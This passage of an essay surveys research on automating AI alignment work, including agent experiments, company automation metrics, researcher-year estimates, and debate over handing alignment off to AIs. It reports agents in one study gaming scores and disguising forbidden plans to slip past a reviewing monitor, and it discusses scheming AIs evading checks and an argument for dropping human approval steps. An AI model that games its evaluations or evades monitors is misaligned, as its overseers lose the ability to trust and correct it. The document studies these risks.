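Chen and colleagues also asked whether a weaker AI could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had skipped most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best set had only about 2,400 examples.

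This is the closest anyone has come to a trial of the plan, but the two models were nearly equal in general capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a system far more capable than its supervisor. The 65% also came from the same kind of score the agent was working to improve, while the released model's training had to cover much more than these ten failures.

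The agents cheated in this study too. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the agents still tend to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

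Chen and colleagues warn that this method can't be used on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also expect alignment research to slow down relative to capabilities research. Half an hour of training was enough to test these fixes, but some failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days, and each test of a fix would then take days too. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement training.

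### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, let the agents decide what would count as success, which people had decided in advance in both Anthropic studies. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles what it can handle. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

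The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too quickly when the tests failed. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three approaches, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried several detectors without success and then wrote a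 paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that the model's internals contained no usable ones. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting over. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research or would reject everything. If they can recognize it, developers could use them to train better agents.

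A second attempt at the table question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although this agent did find realistic data. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. But they don't think more time would have made these papers succeed, because the agents didn't use the time they had.

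Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged their time because they had learned from human writing but work at a very different pace. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, and these agents did not seem to realize it. A faithful copy of a human researcher would have the same problem at first, because it would know only how long research takes at human speed.

None of the three experiments tested conceptual work in Carlsmith's sense, meaning work that people can check only by argument. Data could help answer even the open-ended questions. The agents were good at proposing ideas but poor at rethinking them when they failed, and long theoretical projects consist mostly of rethinking. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge "fuzzier" tasks, such as planning a research project, but the methods found so far did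 not transfer reliably even from chat to code.

### What the companies report about themselves

The companies' own measures are more favorable, but they come from internal data and cover AI research in general, not just alignment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works alone). Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

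Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages rather than on employees' impressions of how much AI helps them, which are a poor guide. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about such impressions. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this kind of measurement, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also measures who did the work rather than how good it was, so both of the rejected papers would probably count as AL4.

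OpenAI similarly claimed in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and need less supervision.

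OpenAI's AI research intern still depends on people to decide what needs to be done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as several agents that each do a limited part of the work. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but eWeek points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

### How much human work an agent-hour replaced

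The three experiments allow a rough conversion from agent time to human time, if a human working day is eight hours.

| Task | Agent time | Human time | Human hours replaced per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 800 hours to reach 0.97 | 112 hours to reach 0.23 | at least 0.14 |
| Known failures with benchmarks | 32 hours to pass the best human idea | up to 34 hours | about 1 |
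| Two open-ended papers | up to 144 hours each | months each | none, judged by the finished papers |

The first figure is a minimum, because the agents must have passed 0.23 well before the end. In the second row, five agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours each, or 32 agent-hours in total. The human researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and spent up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour, so 32 agent-hours cost about $130 and 34 human hours about $5,100. These figures leave out the cost of the chips used for training. The researchers would probably have done better if they had been able to test their ideas.

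If an agent does one human hour of research per hour, it does three working days' worth in a day by never stopping. The agents produced about 160 methods per failure in at most 240 agent-hours, or one every hour and a half, and about half an hour of that was training. Even if they thought instantly, they would work only about three times as fast, or nine times human speed, far below the 50 times in the running example.

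The evidence also suggests a different value for the quality factor. The example used 0.1 for all alignment work. On problems with good benchmarks, q could be close to 1, while on the two open-ended questions it was close to zero. Suppose the developer assigns its 10,000 alignment copies only to problems with good benchmarks, and they work at today's measured speed. With a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.7, three months would yield

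(10,000 × 1)^0.7 × 3 × 0.25 ≈ 470 researcher-years

With instant thinking, it would be about 1,400, close to the 1,600 in the earlier version of the example. But all of that work would go to failures that someone already knows how to measure. Each copy would also do only nine months of human work in the window, or a little over two years with instant thinking, instead of 12.5 years.

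## How much work aligning superhuman systems might take

At today's measured speed, the copies in the running example would do about 470 researcher-years of alignment work in three months, and under more favorable assumptions they would do 12,500. Whether either amount is enough depends on how hard it is to align a stronger system, which nobody has measured. The people who have thought most about this rarely estimate the amount of work. Some compare alignment with past engineering projects, while others give probabilities or a number of calendar years. Only estimates in researcher-years or serial years can be compared directly with the imitators' output.

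### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram of the disagreement, with curves showing how difficult different groups expect alignment to be. Its scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP (an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly) to "impossible". Olah did not attach amounts of work to these labels.

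Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If developers only had to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, he would rate the problem no harder than the steam engine, and he expects companies to manage that. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because the difficult parts haven't appeared yet. People can still read and judge what current models do, and the misaligned models found so far have mostly been easy to detect, often because they wrote out their reasoning. He worries most about training AI systems on long tasks such as running a company, because these tasks reward them for gathering resources and influence. Early in 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, but that probability can't be converted into researcher-years.

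*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easy end of the scale. It predicts that people will fail even at that level unless governments and AI developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. Even if aligning superhuman systems takes little work, that work won't get done unless someone assigns enough copies to it.

Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since today's models aren't really superhuman. He gives neither a number nor a comparison for how much work aligning superhuman systems might take.

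*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to convert Olah's comparisons into person-years. It uses rough estimates from language models, so the figures are accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

| Project | Person-years | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 6,000 to 60,000, if someone solves it | 55 years so far |
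| AI safety and alignment | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | 25 years so far |

He thinks alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo, and guesses that the field is 10–20% done. His middle estimate of the work so far is about 10,000 person-years, which would leave 40,000 to 90,000 person-years to do. Using the low and high ends of his estimate of the work so far would widen that range to between 14,000 and 240,000.

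This is the most direct estimate in researcher-years, but it depends heavily on one person's guess about how much of the work is done. Person-year totals also combine different kinds of work. Boiler inspectors make up about two thirds of the steam engine total. Inventors, physicists and safety engineers account for only about 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, which is the fairer comparison for a supply of research.

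P versus NP may need no more labor than steam engine safety did, yet it is still unsolved after 55 years. Few people are able to work on it, and it would be hard to hire more. The author notes that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking that money can't buy, rather than how much work it takes. If alignment falls in that range, years of sequential work matter more than total researcher-years. He doubts that it does, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another and patching the gaps.

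### Decades of new ideas

A 2026 essay that condenses Ryan Greenblatt's arguments for an early handoff gives an explicit figure for the time needed. It imagines a responsible AI company with a lead of one to twelve months. A rival may be three months from a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without new chips. To deal with that, the company has to build extremely powerful AI itself, and doing so safely would take breakthroughs in machine learning, philosophy and the study of agency. The author supposes that these amount to 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. Against a three-month lead,

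required speed-up = 25 / 0.25 to 125 / 0.25 = 100 to 500

The author offers no evidence for the figure of 25 to 125 years and warns that the essay adds no rigor to Greenblatt's case. The figure is useful mainly for showing how the rest of the argument depends on it.

It isn't clear whether these are serial years. The essay gets the required speed-up from three factors. The AIs think 50 times as fast as people, working around the clock adds a factor of 3, and expanding from 1,000 humans to 100,000 AIs adds a factor of 10 to 20. Together these give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000, well above 500. The last factor implies a parallelization penalty λ between 0.5 and 0.65. The baseline of 1,000 humans also implies that a year of progress is a year's work by a field of about 1,000 people, so the requirement is 25,000 to 125,000 researcher-years. That is close to the 40,000 to 90,000 above, but both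 estimates are loose guesses, and their agreement doesn't change that.

If the 25 to 125 years were instead one long chain of ideas, like the long pieces in Soares's toy model, extra copies would not help. Speed and long hours would give a factor of 150, or about 37 years of thought in three months. In the running example, the 50-fold speed-up already includes the long hours, so three months would give only 12.5 serial years, half of the low estimate of 25.

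The example does no better even if the work can be divided among many researchers. With 5% of the copies on alignment and one attempt in ten succeeding, the fleet has the equivalent of 1,000 sound researchers at a time, the same number as the human field in the essay. Their only advantage is working 50 times as fast, so they make 12.5 years of progress in three months. At λ = 0.7, making 25 years of progress in that time would take 2.7 times as many copies, or about 13% of the fleet. Making 125 years of progress would take 27 times as many, which is more than the whole fleet.

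Some people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect a much longer wait. A comment on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes MIRI's position as a slim hope that nobody builds superhuman AI until much smarter and wiser researchers exist. The commenter thinks producing such researchers will probably take centuries, unless improving human thinking with technology turns out to be easier than most people expect. If the commenter is right, no number of accurate copies of today's researchers would be enough, because today's researchers aren't smart or wise enough.

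One MIRI staff member, who said their views weren't typical of the institute, was confident that superintelligence tomorrow would be a disaster. They expected to remain confident of that for at least a thousand days, or nearly three years, and maybe many times longer. This estimate is in calendar time and doesn't assume any fast AI researchers.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also frames the question in calendar time. Its *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize the plan as replacing a race with roughly a decade of slower development, partly to allow time to solve alignment. The length of the delay doesn't show how much research the project thinks is necessary, because a decade of work would be 500 serial years for copies running at 50 times human speed but ten for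 people. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's writers said that people should mostly be handing the work to AIs by then, but conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs good enough at philosophy for this.

### Oversight against the risk from rivals

If the work needs a speed-up of 100 or more, people may not have time to check it. The early-handoff essay treats this as a choice between two kinds of risk. A company that checks its AIs closely is safer if they are scheming, but it gets less done and is more exposed to rivals. In symbols,

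total risk = *p* × *c* + *e*

Here *p* is the chance that the AIs are scheming, *c* is the chance that scheming AIs would succeed despite the checks, and *e* is the risk from rivals and other outside dangers. The essay's argument has this form, though the essay gives no formula.

The company can spend more of its lead training larger models, which reason better but are more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. It can spend time testing and retraining the models it has, which lowers *p* but leaves less time to use them. It can also have people and weaker, trusted AIs check the work more closely, which lowers *c* but raises *e*, because the AIs doing the work have to wait for people to catch up.

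To hold *c* to 5%, people would have to read the AIs' research, learn their new techniques and build new intuitions, which the essay's author thinks is roughly as hard as doing the research. Methods such as having AIs debate each other might allow a tenfold speed-up under safe oversight, but not a hundredfold one. A tenfold speed-up gives only two and a half years of progress in three months. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up requires human involvement to take less than 1% of the time the work would take people, and a 500-fold speed-up requires less than 0.2%.

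The author therefore concludes that for some plausible values the company should hand off early and stop making the AIs wait for approval. Without checks, *c* is close to 1, so compared with oversight that holds *c* to 5%, a handoff lowers the total risk only if it cuts *e* by more than 0.95 × *p*. If there is a 10% chance that the AIs are scheming, the risk from rivals has to fall by more than 9.5 percentage points. Greenblatt has guessed that AIs able to automate safety research would have about a 40% chance of scheming if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. The risk from rivals would then have to fall by more than 38 points, so testing for scheming before the handoff matters a great deal.

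The company should also hand off the work to the weakest AIs that can do it, since weaker models are less likely to scheme and training them uses up less of the company's lead. On this argument, those AIs need to match human experts at conceptual work. AIs that fall noticeably short can't stay on track without supervision, and conceptual tasks are hard to break into pieces they could manage. If the company waits too long to hand off, its AIs may no longer be able to finish in time. It then has to train stronger ones, which uses up more of the lead and may force it to train stronger ones again.

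The essay lists three weaknesses in this reasoning. First, it assumes a company that is willing to slow down for safety, which may not exist. Second, it counts a catastrophe after one month as no worse than one after six, although governments might act or the rival might be delayed in the extra five months. Third, larger models might scheme less if they could learn from fewer and better training tasks.

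The essay also recommends that people outside the companies help make AIs better at conceptual reasoning, which companies neglect because AI research and development is more profitable. A company could then hand off alignment research to a smaller model. One commenter found this logic compelling but worried that a model that reasons better about its own goals is more likely to discover that they differ from its developers' goals.

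### A large amount of ordinary research

Aligning superhuman systems may not take decades of new ideas. In the discussion of Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, one commenter argued that ordinary machine-learning research, without a deep theory of minds, could make the worst kinds of misalignment much less likely. In these cases, an AI deliberately gives misleading results on tests or does something plainly dangerous. The commenter guessed that a huge amount of such research, done very well and at the right time, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. AIs that could handle week-long machine-learning tasks but had no interesting ideas might speed up safety work five to ten times.

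A critic called it a wild guess that ordinary research makes up most of what alignment needs. The critic said anyone who knew of a path to alignment through ordinary research should write it down and ask a funder to spend a billion dollars hiring every capable machine-learning researcher at once. The commenter replied that there was only a long list of things that would help, and that much of it would be far easier with powerful AIs to experiment on. The commenter added that the work was hard to verify and hard to scale up with money.

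After reading a draft of the list, the critic accepted that most of the work couldn't start yet, but still rejected the figures. The critic argued that the measures would tend to succeed or fail together, so a 90% cut in risk was too much to expect. The critic also argued that AIs would have to be able to do more than 90% of the work to speed it up five to ten times, given the time people spend explaining and correcting. Even without that time, Amdahl's law requires AIs to do at least 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one.

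This view doesn't include an estimate of how many researcher-years or serial years are needed, only a fall in probability from 50% to 5% and the phrase "huge amounts". On this view, the work needed is the kind imitators would be best at, because experiments with familiar methods divide well among copies and depend less on a single long line of thought. Anthropic's agents have already made progress on failures that benchmarks can measure. This shows that AIs can do this kind of research, but not that this kind of research is enough, which was the critic's question.

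### Aligning only the next system

Both the decades of ideas and the large number of experiments are for aligning superintelligence. In a 2023 interview, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter system, and that perhaps no one alive could solve the problem. He thought people only needed to solve the easier problem of aligning the next generation of AI. The Superalignment team's four-year deadline, which he discussed on AXRP, doesn't measure how much work alignment would take.

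Greenblatt has developed the idea furthest. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, he considers what people should do if they have little time. He proposes deferring to AIs just capable enough to automate safety research, and letting them do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors and of making strategic decisions. These AIs need only be good enough that each generation makes the next one better aligned and wiser, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. He leaves scheming aside as a separate problem, and says that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks.

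Greenblatt measures the later work with a "tax". This compares the effort needed to keep the AIs trustworthy at each level of capability with the effort needed to reach that level. The tax could be negligible if people found lasting solutions before the handoff, or the AIs might have to spend ten times as much effort on trustworthiness as on capabilities. It converts easily into the alignment share:

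*a* = tax / (1 + tax)

The 5% share of copies in the running example covers a tax of about 5%. A tax of 100% would require half the copies, and a tax of 1,000% would require 91%. Greenblatt expects the tax to become small eventually, partly because he thinks abundant thinking, relative to chips, helps alignment work more than it helps capabilities research.

He also thinks that if the initial AIs are good enough, there is probably a better than 90% chance that they would manage the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 50 times human speed, a month is about four serial years, far less than 25. But the AIs wouldn't have to finish in that month, because they could gain more time by negotiating with or sabotaging rivals, lobbying for new policies or giving other companies better alignment methods.

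In an exchange with the MIRI staff member, Greenblatt estimated how much work such AIs could do. He assumed 3 million years of AI labor per calendar year, at 50 times human speed, with 20% going to alignment and 80% to capabilities. In two months, alignment would get the equivalent of 10,000 top experts working for eight years, and in six months, 25 years. That is 80,000 and 250,000 researcher-years, before any penalty for working in parallel. He thought the situation would probably be fine unless AI progress was very fast, alignment was very difficult, or alignment research was short of computing power.

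The MIRI staff member thought the argument was close to circular, since it begins with AIs that are already almost perfectly aligned. They saw no reason to think the remaining safety work was much smaller than the capabilities work needed to reach superintelligence. If the two are about equal, the tax is about 100%, and a 20% share for safety covers only a quarter of it. Greenblatt concluded that their real disagreement was about whether developers could align the first human-level AIs at all.

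The AIs must match top human experts at safety research and stay aligned through decades' worth of serial thinking. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting them to work safely for any reasonable period, such as a month, and that extending a month to a decade is easier, partly because the AIs can help. He also tentatively thinks they could manage without learning as well as top experts do, because they can make up for it with more data. Byrnes's argument against models with fixed weights counts against both guesses.

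Deferring to a stronger system would speed up the later work, but Greenblatt mostly dismisses this as a reason to wait. People will need at least a few months to make the first handoff safe, so it makes little difference whether the AIs then run 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

### Solving the problem before the handoff

John Wentworth thinks that safely handing alignment research off to AIs would save people little of the hard work. He worries about "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* cites his argument that slop is a more likely route to catastrophe than scheming, and calls it plausible. To hand off safely, people must be able to tell slop from good research and build an AI whose more powerful descendants will stay aligned. Wentworth considers these two problems the core of aligning superintelligence, so in his view anyone who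 could solve them well enough to hand off would already have done the hard part.

He doesn't say how long the core would take, so his view gives no estimate of the work required, in either unit. But it does imply that people would have to do most of the work themselves, at human speed, before they could trust the copies. Adding copies or making them faster would then help only with what was left.

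When asked whether he would say the same about handing the problem to aliens or to another group of humans, Wentworth answered that the aliens would kill us through slop, while with humans it would depend on the details. The answer about humans matters for imitators, because a perfectly faithful copy is as close as a machine can come to another group of humans. But one of Clymer's critics argued that if machine learning could produce copies that faithful, alignment would be pretty much solved. In that case, the difficult work would be making the imitators, and developers would have to finish it before the window opened.

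Clymer answers, as with his simulated safety team, that the AIs need only be as capable and earnest as the people they replace. He guesses that humans with a very long time to work on safety would succeed, since societies tend to set up institutions that correct their mistakes. The critic replied that most groups of humans asked to solve alignment would eventually decide to do something else. We know from long experience how people change their minds, but an AI's goals could change in stranger ways. Clymer pointed to Claude's apparent respect for the law, but the critic thought that good behavior now is poor evidence of what an AI will want after years of reflection.

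Greenblatt's basin argument is a more direct reply to Wentworth, because it requires only a good start and leaves the rest of the problem to the AIs. It works if a slightly flawed AI can recognize and correct its own flaws. If an AI makes mistakes that look right to both people and itself, it may pass that flaw on to every successor.

Hubinger takes a position between them. He calls using automated researchers for the hard parts of alignment a very good plan, but gives several reasons for people to work on those parts now. Alignment research will probably still need a lot of human involvement when the hard problems arrive, and people who have never worked on those problems won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to judge it. The AIs may also need more time than a race allows. And aligning the automated researcher could require solving some of the hard problems, if they appear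 before AIs are good enough to help.
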